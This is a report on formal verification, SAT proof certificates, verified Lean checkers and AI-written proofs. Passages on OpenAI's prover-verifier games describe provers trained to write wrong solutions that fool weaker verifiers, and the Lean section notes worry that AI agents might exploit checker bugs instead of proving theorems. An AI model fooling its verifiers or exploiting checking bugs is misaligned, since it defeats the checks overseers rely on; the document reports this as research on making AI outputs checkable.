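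A more recent case involved libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of libcrux's developers, describes a bug in the layer of code that gives the library access to special processor instructions. The bug was outside the verified code, but users still got corrupted results from a library they had been told was verified. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers should say exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under what assumptions.

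These results are good evidence that proof removes bugs from the code it covers. They also suggest that a verified reasoner's failures would come from the software around it or from someone having proved the wrong property.

### Proofs written by AI

A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so an unreliable author can keep trying until one passes. Kleppmann therefore considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models and predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming.

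*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could do vericoding, which means writing both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The team collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. They usually gave a model five attempts at each, returning the checker's error messages after a failure. They also screened for cheating, such as using Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

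| Language | Who supplies the proof steps | Tasks solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Mostly an automatic solver | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | Mostly an automatic solver | 44% |
| Lean | The model | 27% |

The three sets of tasks were different, so the table is only a rough comparison of the languages.

In DafnyBench, an older and easier test, the model gets a finished program and has to supply the missing invariants and hints. Bursuc and colleagues reported that the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model solved about 89%, and 96% is the share that at least one model solved. Most of the vericoding tasks also involve a single function, so neither test measures the ability to verify a large program.

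The projects of 2026 are better evidence about scale. Lean (2026), the project that develops the proof assistant, gives figures for work by Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore on the borrow checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Using Anthropic's Claude for the routine cases, Sergey finished 39,000 lines of proof in 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

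In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify the complete kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework.

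The xv6 developers had not designed it for verification. The proof covers much that the original seL4 proof left out, including several processor cores, interrupts at almost any moment, the boot code, and a file system that survives power failures. It also covers the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. To keep this manageable, the researchers used separation logic, in which each piece of a proof refers only to the memory and devices that its code owns. They could then verify a function without considering what the other cores were doing, except where cores share data under a stated invariant. They found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one in the official formal description of the processor.

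The largest project by volume covered existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For each of the 239 entry points, the proof shows that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude could not complete proofs for some other targets.

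The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 33 lines per instruction, compared with 183 for xv6, because showing that a program never crashes is much easier than showing that it does the right thing. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed. The proofs assume that each program has a single thread and runs on correct hardware.

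In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a widely used messaging app, down to machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean.

### An estimate for a million-line reasoner

Verifying all of a million-line reasoner would take 500,000 person-days at seL4's rate of half a person-day per line. At 220 working days a year, that is about 2,300 person-years, slightly more than the common estimates for all the work on Cyc. The proof would have 23 million lines.

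The xv6 project gives a newer rate. If both researchers worked full time on each of the 102 days, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.03 per line of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 31,000 person-days, or 140 person-years, and produce 240 million lines of proof. The labour falls by a factor of 16. Sergey's estimate for the Move checker implies a reduction of only four or five times, so the reasoner would take roughly 500 person-years.

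| | seL4 rate (2009) | xv6 rate (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days per line of code | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Labour for a million lines | 2,300 person-years | 140 person-years |
| Proof for a million lines | 23 million lines | 240 million lines |

A team of 50 could do 140 person-years of work in about three years. The volume of proof is no longer an obstacle either, since Claude wrote three-quarters as much in a few weeks. Proving that the reasoner never crashes would take even less work. At the xv6 ratio, a million lines of code compile to about 1.3 million instructions, which would need around 44 million lines of proof.

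The estimate's weak point is its assumption that labour grows in proportion to program size. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied seL4 and other large Isabelle proofs and found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proves, including the definitions the statement depends on. A million-line reasoner is 150 times as long as xv6. If its specification grew in proportion and nobody could split it up, its proof would be about 22,500 times as long as xv6's, and the labour could reach 21,000 person-years.

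Engineers avoid this by dividing a program into parts with short specifications, so that the proof of each part can ignore the insides of the others. A reasoner whose methods all read and change the same pool of facts would be hard to divide. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe saving work another way, by generating the code and its proof together, but this requires programmers to write in a more restricted language.

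On the other hand, AI models are improving quickly, and the xv6 figure includes building a framework that later projects can reuse. A strong reasoner might also need far fewer than a million lines if it relied mainly on search, like the chess and checkers programs.

### The specification

Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on Rocq to check their 1.6 million lines of proof and did not read them. They still had to plan the proof, design its layers and decide what to prove. Their instructions to Claude totaled about three times the length of their paper.

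Anyone who relies on the result has to understand the main theorem, which covers what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can only output "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program spying on another. A person has to notice gaps like these, because the checker only confirms that the theorem has been proved.

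Mistakes in specifications are common even for small programs. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their specifications by hand, they found a few that a trivial program could satisfy. For the division program above, someone careless might require only that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r*. A program that always returned a quotient of 0 and a remainder of *a* would then meet the specification, and the proof would be valid.

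*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, describes verifying the mathematics behind one of the company's systems, VEIL. The verification took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it exposed a real bug. Reviewing the definitions and theorem statements became the main demand on people's time. Some contained mistakes that weakened what the theorems guaranteed, and the team noticed most of the problems only after building a tool for reading the definitions and statements.

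Outsiders can also misjudge what a proof covers. In 2025 Succinct announced a project with Nethermind to verify all the core components of another of its products, a virtual machine called SP1 Hypercube. Gunton later wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that the proofs established strong security properties for certain parts but had known limits, and that reviewers had since found further gaps.

Anthropic's researchers reduced the work of writing specifications by reusing tests. The libraries already had programs that fed them random inputs and checked for crashes, and the researchers turned each of these tests into a theorem about all inputs up to the size limit. This works for any program with such tests, including a reasoner, but the theorem covers only what the tests check, so a reasoner proven never to crash could still draw false conclusions.

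In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, which had no existing formal specification, and proved that the interpreter matched a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the researchers compared the new interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the rest were known special cases. These tests are good evidence that the account is right, but they don't prove it.

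For a program that only proves theorems, the main requirement can be as short as "every statement it outputs follows from the axioms." A program that gives medical or legal advice needs a much longer specification, and experts may disagree about what belongs in it. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, lists this among the field's biggest challenges in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*. Complex rules often contain contradictions that nobody notices until people try to agree on what the rules mean. Cook's colleagues ran into this when they tried to settle exactly what Amazon's own cloud access policies mean.

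## What does a search lose when it must leave a proof that can be checked?

Developers can require a reasoner to produce a certificate with every answer instead of verifying the whole reasoner. SAT solvers, whose rules and search methods were written by hand, are the best-measured example. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or reports that there are none. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and plan schedules, and mathematicians use them to settle conjectures.

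If a formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to certify, like "prime" in the earlier example, because there is no such assignment to show. The SAT Competition, a regular contest for SAT solvers, counts an "unsatisfiable" answer only if the solver also supplies a proof that passes a checker. Developers have therefore had to measure and reduce the overhead of producing proofs.

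### Clause learning and its certificate

Solvers work on formulas written as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its parts to be true. These four clauses have no solution, because each rules out one of the four ways to assign A and B:

1. A or B
2. A or not B
3. not A or B
4. not A or not B

A clause-learning solver might start by guessing that A is false. Clause 1 then forces B to be true, but clause 2 forces it to be false. The solver traces this conflict back to its guess and adds a new clause, "A". With A true, clause 3 forces B to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. This second conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

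Learned clauses save far more work on large formulas. If the solver has guessed a thousand values and traces a conflict to three of them, the new clause has three parts and rules out an eighth of all possible assignments.

The proof is essentially a list of the learned clauses. *Efficient Proof Checking implementing LRAT proofs in CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, 2023) gives a proof for this formula in DRAT, the standard format. A DRAT proof can also delete clauses that are no longer needed, so the checker has fewer to consider. Without the deletions, the proof for this formula has three lines, in which 1 stands for A, 2 stands for B and a 0 ends each clause.

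```
1 0
2 0
0
```

The lines add "A", then "B", then the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. To test the first line, the checker assumes that A is false and follows the forced values until it reaches the same conflict as the solver. This contradiction means that "A" must follow from the formula. The test is called reverse unit propagation. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) reports that almost all the clauses that the leading solver CaDiCaL produces pass it.

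The checker still has to find the clauses that force each value, and there may be millions to look through. A more detailed format, LRAT, numbers the clauses and lists the ones to use, in order:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 2 0 5 3 0
7 0 5 6 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, "A", and gives clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. An LRAT checker never has to search, so it is simple enough to verify. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced the format, describes two verified checkers. An ordinary, unverified program can convert DRAT into LRAT, because the verified checker rejects the result if the conversion went wrong. Proof checkers for mathematics divide the work in the same way.

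### The cost of writing and checking proofs

Checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes a negligible amount of time, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021). Much of the DRAT checking time is spent reconstructing how each clause was derived. The solver already had this information, but the DRAT format has no place to record it.

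Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, changed CaDiCaL to write LRAT proofs directly, which took about two months of programming. They tested it on unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. Writing the proofs slowed the solver by 5%. Writing and checking them, with a verified checker at the end, added 30% to the solving time. The competition's usual method, which uses DRAT proofs, added 180%.

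A solver records every clause it learns, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones the proof will need. Pollitt and colleagues therefore included a trimming program that works backwards from the empty clause and keeps only the clauses that the proof uses. It often cut proofs to a half or a third of their original size. For one family of problems based on Sudoku, 99% of the proof was unnecessary.

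The need for proofs can also change which solver is best. In 2025 CaDiCaL was still slower than the related solver Kissat at solving alone, but it was faster when checking time was included. The 2025 SAT Competition left ample time for slow checking, giving each solver 5,000 seconds per problem and the checking programs 45,000.

### Proofs of 200 terabytes and two petabytes

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot.

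*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains how to turn the problem into clauses. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple gets two clauses, which together prevent its three numbers from all being in the same group. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are "*x*₃ or *x*₄ or *x*₅" and "not *x*₃ or not *x*₄ or not *x*₅". A valid split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

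There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to split 7,825 numbers into two groups. Heule and colleagues broke the problem into many smaller cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. Their proof, in the DRAT format, takes up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte certificate that anyone can use to regenerate the proof.

Another team repeated the computation in the same year with a formally verified checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports 508 processor-days for solving, 871 for converting the proof to a more detailed format and 2,608 for checking it. Conversion and checking together took nearly seven times as long as solving, compared with the 30% that Pollitt and colleagues reported seven years later for more ordinary problems. The added detail expanded the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker confirmed only that the clauses have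 no solution, so someone still had to make sure that they described Graham's problem correctly.

Heule (2017) produced a proof ten times as large in *Schur Number Five*. The problem is to find the largest *n* for which the numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured so that no *a*, *b* and *c* with *a* + *b* = *c* all have the same colour. With two colours the answer is 4, and the proof is short. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. So 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours the answer is 160, and the proof takes up two petabytes. A verified checker needed about 36 processor-years to confirm it, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

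More recent projects use the methods that need less computation. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The SAT solver CaDiCaL wrote the LRAT proofs directly, and a verified checker confirmed them.

Nobody could read proofs of this size. They are very strong evidence that the answers are right, but a mathematician would learn almost nothing from them about why 7,825 is the limit.

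### A verified solver compared with checked answers

The alternative is to prove the solver itself correct, so that its answers need no certificates. IsaSAT is the most advanced solver of this kind. Its main theorem is that it returns a solution if one exists and otherwise reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, although it may answer "unknown" if the formula outgrows the available memory structures. *A more Pragmatic CDCL for IsaSAT and targetting LLVM* (Fleury and Lammich, 2023) puts the proof at about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, the same length as the original proof of the seL4 kernel.

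IsaSAT solves far fewer problems than the best unverified solvers. The project's page *IsaSAT Releases* reports that IsaSAT solved 137 of the problems from the 2021 competition and Kissat solved 283. An improved version of IsaSAT solved 198 in 2022. IsaSAT came last in the 2022 SAT Competition, but it won a 2021 contest on chip-design problems, where every other entrant was unverified and the time limit was only 200 seconds.

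The proof does not slow the program down when it runs. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020), a simpler verified solver ran as fast as an unverified C# version of the same program and half as fast as a C++ version. The programming languages probably explain the difference. IsaSAT's history also suggests that the gap between verified and unverified solvers has causes other than the proof. The original version solved 40 of the 2022 competition problems. Generating more efficient code raised this to 98, and better heuristics and simplifying the formula during the search raised it to 166.

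The proof does slow down development, because each new technique needs its own proof. IsaSAT still lacked variable elimination, a standard technique that removes variables from the formula and later reconstructs their values. Fleury and Lammich's framework could not yet express a step that changes the solutions in this way.

The theorem also does not cover speed. The version of IsaSAT entered in the 2022 competition gave correct answers, but it restarted its search far too rarely and discarded learned clauses far too often. Its developer missed the problem because the program swapped the two statistics in its output. With the scheduling fixed, IsaSAT solved 198 of the problems from 2021 instead of 176.

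These results favour checking certificates over verifying the whole solver. Checking CaDiCaL's answers adds about 30% to the running time, while the 2022 version of IsaSAT solves 30% fewer problems than Kissat. Fleury and Lammich themselves describe verifying a whole solver as orders of magnitude more complex than checking a certificate. With a verified solver, however, nobody has to store or check a proof after each run.

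### Techniques that the proof format kept out

The 30% figure applies to techniques that the format can record with little overhead. Parity reasoning, which is useful in cryptography, was not one of them. A parity constraint fixes whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Suppose an even number of A, B and C are true, and an odd number of B, C and D. Adding the two constraints cancels B and C, so exactly one of A and D is true. A program can do this with hundreds of constraints at once, the way students solve simultaneous equations. An ordinary clause-learning solver works with the eight clauses that express the two constraints, and for some large sets of parity constraints its proofs have to be exponentially long.

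DRAT can express parity reasoning, but the proofs are too long to be practical. Gocht and Nordström (2022), in *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, measured this by comparing DRAT with VeriPB, a richer format, on 39 competition problems. MiniSat, an old solver, could solve these problems with the help of parity reasoning, but Kissat, which had won the 2020 competition, could not.

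| | No proof | VeriPB proof | DRAT proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to solve | 0.01 s | 0.02 s | 2.72 s |
| Average time to check | – | 1.29 s | 1,092 s |

VeriPB treats true as 1 and false as 0, and writes clauses as inequalities. "A or B" becomes A + B ≥ 1. A proof can add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, or divide them and round up. For example, 2A + 2B ≥ 1 becomes A + B ≥ 1, because A + B must be a whole number. A proof can also introduce new variables. The two parity constraints above become

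A + B + C = 2*y* and B + C + D = 2*z* + 1,

where *y* and *z* are new. Adding them gives A + D + 2B + 2C = 2*y* + 2*z* + 1, so A + D is odd. The proof can record the combination as a simple addition, much as the solver performed it.

Checking a VeriPB proof still took over 100 times as long as solving the problem for these very easy problems, and about ten times as long for most problems in a cryptographic set. Parity reasoning did not help MiniSat solve more of the cryptographic problems, so the technique that the format had excluded does not help on every kind of problem.

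Solvers that relied on parity reasoning, counting arguments or symmetry nevertheless could not enter the competition's main track, which required proofs. Gocht and Nordström found this somewhat paradoxical, because the requirement had done much to advance the field and now risked holding back better solvers.

Symmetry posed a different problem. In the Pythagorean triples problem, swapping the two groups turns any valid split into another valid split. A solver can therefore assume that the number 5 is in the first group, which halves the search. This assumption doesn't change whether a valid split exists, but it does not follow from the formula, because a valid split could have 5 in the second group. DRAT allows a proof to add some assumptions of this kind, but nobody had found an efficient way to use it for symmetries in general.

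*Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) solved this by adding a rule to VeriPB. The proof puts all assignments in an order, such as dictionary order. It may add a constraint if the symmetry turns every solution that violates the constraint into a solution that comes earlier. The earliest solution cannot violate the constraint, so if the formula has any solutions, at least one remains. The check does not depend on how the solver found the symmetry.

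Even the formally verified IsaSAT had proofs rejected in the 2023 competition. If the original clauses contain "A" but never "not A", setting A to true cannot make them unsolvable, so IsaSAT adds "A" as a new clause. A DRAT checker accepts this step only if "not A" is also missing from the learned clauses, because it cannot distinguish them from the original ones. Other solvers avoid this rejection by deleting every learned clause that contains the variable, which may remove useful clauses.

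By 2025, entrants in the SAT Competition could choose among verified checkers for LRAT, the similar format GRAT, and VeriPB. They could use the excluded techniques again, but only after researchers had spent years designing rules to justify them. A hand-built reasoner with many specialised methods, like Cyc with its thousand modules, would need the same work for each method that its proof format could not already express.

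### Short certificates and the question of NP and coNP

Richer formats shorten many proofs, but perhaps no format with an efficient checker has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. A proof is short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, and a checker is efficient if its running time has the same kind of limit.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient checker can confirm. Whether a formula is satisfiable is a question in NP, because a satisfying assignment is a short certificate. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" answer has such a certificate. Whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a question in coNP, because a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is "no".

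Suppose every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that could be checked efficiently. Unsatisfiability would then belong to NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that an efficient program can translate any question in NP into a question about whether some formula is satisfiable. The same program translates any question in coNP into one about whether a formula is unsatisfiable, so every coNP question would also belong to NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" shows that every NP question would belong to coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

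Most complexity theorists expect that NP does not equal coNP, but no one has proved it. If they are right, every possible proof format leaves some unsatisfiable formulas without short proofs. A stronger formal system can still make particular proofs much shorter, as the speed-up theorems of logic show.

A clause-learning solver would lose very little by having to leave a checkable proof. Its certificate is a record of its own steps, so a huge certificate means that the search was also huge. If a program were fast and always right about unsatisfiability, the record of its run would be a short certificate. No such program exists unless NP equals coNP.

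A fast program could still be right about most formulas, including some that have no short proof. Anyone who accepted only certified answers would have to discard its correct answers about those formulas. Such a program might be a learned system that had picked up reliable but unproven patterns, or a hand-built one with good heuristics.

The argument covers only written certificates, not exchanges in which the checker asks random questions. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in 1990 that, in a short exchange of this kind, a powerful enough prover can convince an efficient checker that a formula is unsatisfiable, with a negligible chance of error. In their method, the prover has to add up values over all possible assignments, which is far more work than a SAT solver usually does.

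### Training language models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI borrowed the idea of a prover and a verifier to make language models' answers easier to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

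The researchers then tried to train for accuracy and checkability together. In each round, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the larger model's training compute. They then trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The researchers added the prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

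By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the original model. The prover had also become better at solving the problems, but its accuracy had risen only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with checkability training and 80% without.

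A trained verifier offers much weaker assurance than an LRAT checker, which accepts only valid proofs. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by training new provers solely to fool them. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round of training, but each attack was limited to 8,000 training steps, and a longer or different one might have succeeded. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until the fourth round. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

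Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated how much accuracy a model must lose to make its solutions easy to check. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, so pressure to be clear may have interfered with its reasoning. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to rewrite the solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee tested this remedy with Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, which answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly. They then trained a second copy as a translator, to rewrite each solution so that a verifier would accept it while keeping the solver's answer. The translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy fell only to 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable, by a method similar to the 2024 one, scored only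 22.3%.

That last figure probably overstates the tax, because the single model had no chance to reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, but they observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

In SAT solving, the work is split similarly: the solver writes a terse DRAT proof, and a separate program adds the details that the checker needs. This works because a DRAT proof already contains every important step, but a language model's solution may leave some out. If the model guessed the right answer or reached it by a faulty argument, the translator would have to find a valid argument itself, and on problems harder than grade-school arithmetic that could be as hard as solving them.

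## Can a small hand-built checker stand behind a learned system that does the searching?

A proof checker can verify proofs from any source, so a huge neural network that nobody understands can do the searching while people trust only the checker. On this argument, requiring proofs barely reduces capability, because the searcher can be as powerful as its developers can make it, as long as it writes its answer as a formal proof.

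The argument faced a demanding test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that he released only a four-page note and code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper. The code was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct.

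### The LCF design

The idea of a small trusted checker goes back to the 1970s. Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored every step of every proof. Dozens of researchers shared a computer with little more than a megabyte of memory, and the proofs soon filled it (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). So Milner designed the next system, Edinburgh LCF, to keep the theorems and discard the steps.

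This created a risk that a faulty program would store something it had never proved. Milner prevented that with a new programming language, ML, in which "theorem" is a type of data, like "number" or "text". ML lets only a few functions create a value of this type, and each carries out one inference rule. One function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If its inputs do not fit that pattern, it returns an error. A proof-search program can therefore contain any number of mistakes, and the worst result is that it fails to find a proof.

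These few functions form the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that determines what counts as proved. Isabelle and HOL4, which researchers used for the seL4 and AKS proofs, both have kernels of this kind. But the system leaves no certificate, so a sceptic who doubts the kernel has nothing to check independently.

### Lean's kernel

Lean stores the whole proof, as Rocq does, so anyone can check it later with a separate program. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. "A implies B" is the type of functions that turn a proof of A into a proof of B. The following lines prove that if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A":

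```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The proof is a function that takes *h*, a proof of "A and B", and pairs its right half with its left half. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes what the kernel does with a theorem like this:

1. It confirms that the name "swap" is new and that the statement is well formed, with no undefined variables.
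2. It works out the type of the proof. The right half of *h* proves B and the left half proves A, so the pair proves "B and A", and the whole function has the type "A and B implies B and A".
3. It compares this type with the statement. The two can look different, because the kernel can calculate and treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same number.
4. If they match, it records the theorem so that later proofs can use it.

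If the function returned the halves in their original order, its type would be "A and B implies A and B", and Lean would reject it as a proof of this statement. People and AI models mostly write proofs with tactics, which are programs that construct these expressions. A tactic can be as complicated as its author likes, because the kernel checks only the finished expression.

### Bugs in the kernel

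In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced the error to a check the kernel had skipped when handling nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Nanoda did make that check, but Kumar's proof had passed an older copy with an unrelated bug, which Nanoda's developer had already fixed. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

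Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blames the design of Lean's kernel, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that it contains too much. Lean builds recursive data types into the kernel. Isabelle and the HOL systems construct them outside it from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson also doubted that stored proofs were worth the memory they take up, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. An OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and two days after Paulson's post de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught every mistake the system found.

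A proof can also look valid because of a bug elsewhere in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The bug made Lean display the blue check marks for a proved theorem beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was short enough to fit in a book's margin. Claude's genuine Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines.

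### Verified checkers

By 2026, AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some Lean users worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to, but still concluded in *Riemann con leche* that the real fix was a checker that had itself been proved correct.

Breitner first had Claude modify nanoda so that it justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The next checker, con-leche, had a single proof, covering every input, that everything it accepts is true in a model built from sets, so it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

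*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib. Checking each answer had worked better than verifying the whole program for SAT solvers, but a proof checker is much smaller and changes less often, so verifying the program was the better choice. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. An error in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other.

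The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, which may look circular. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the proof has to assume something Lean cannot establish, in this case that the set theory used to build the model is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms ZFC are consistent with the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Most mathematicians would accept that assumption, and it is much simpler to state than a list of everything that might be wrong with a program.

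Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write programs and proofs but never the proof checker. Con-leche breaks that rule because it is a proof checker written by AI. This is less risky than it sounds, because an older kernel checked con-leche's own proof and users can still run the other checkers alongside it.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It implies that the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be. The formal statement is short. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s* other than 1, then *s* either is a negative even number or has real part 1/2. This statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to write their own.

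An author could still mislead readers about what was proved by altering a definition deep in the code or using a character that looks just like another. To rule this out, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used a byte-for-byte copy of the official Mathlib.

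Sutherland, at MIT, ran most of the checks on the day of the release, with Claude's help. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland had compiled it with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-cutting bug, so compilation alone would have left some doubt. The independent checkers therefore worked from an exported copy, a 62-gigabyte data file that cannot run code. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64.

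The con-leche version supplied with Lean had given no verdict because it did not support one kind of data type in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. A sound checker can be incomplete in this way without endangering its users, who only have to find a checker that can handle the proof.

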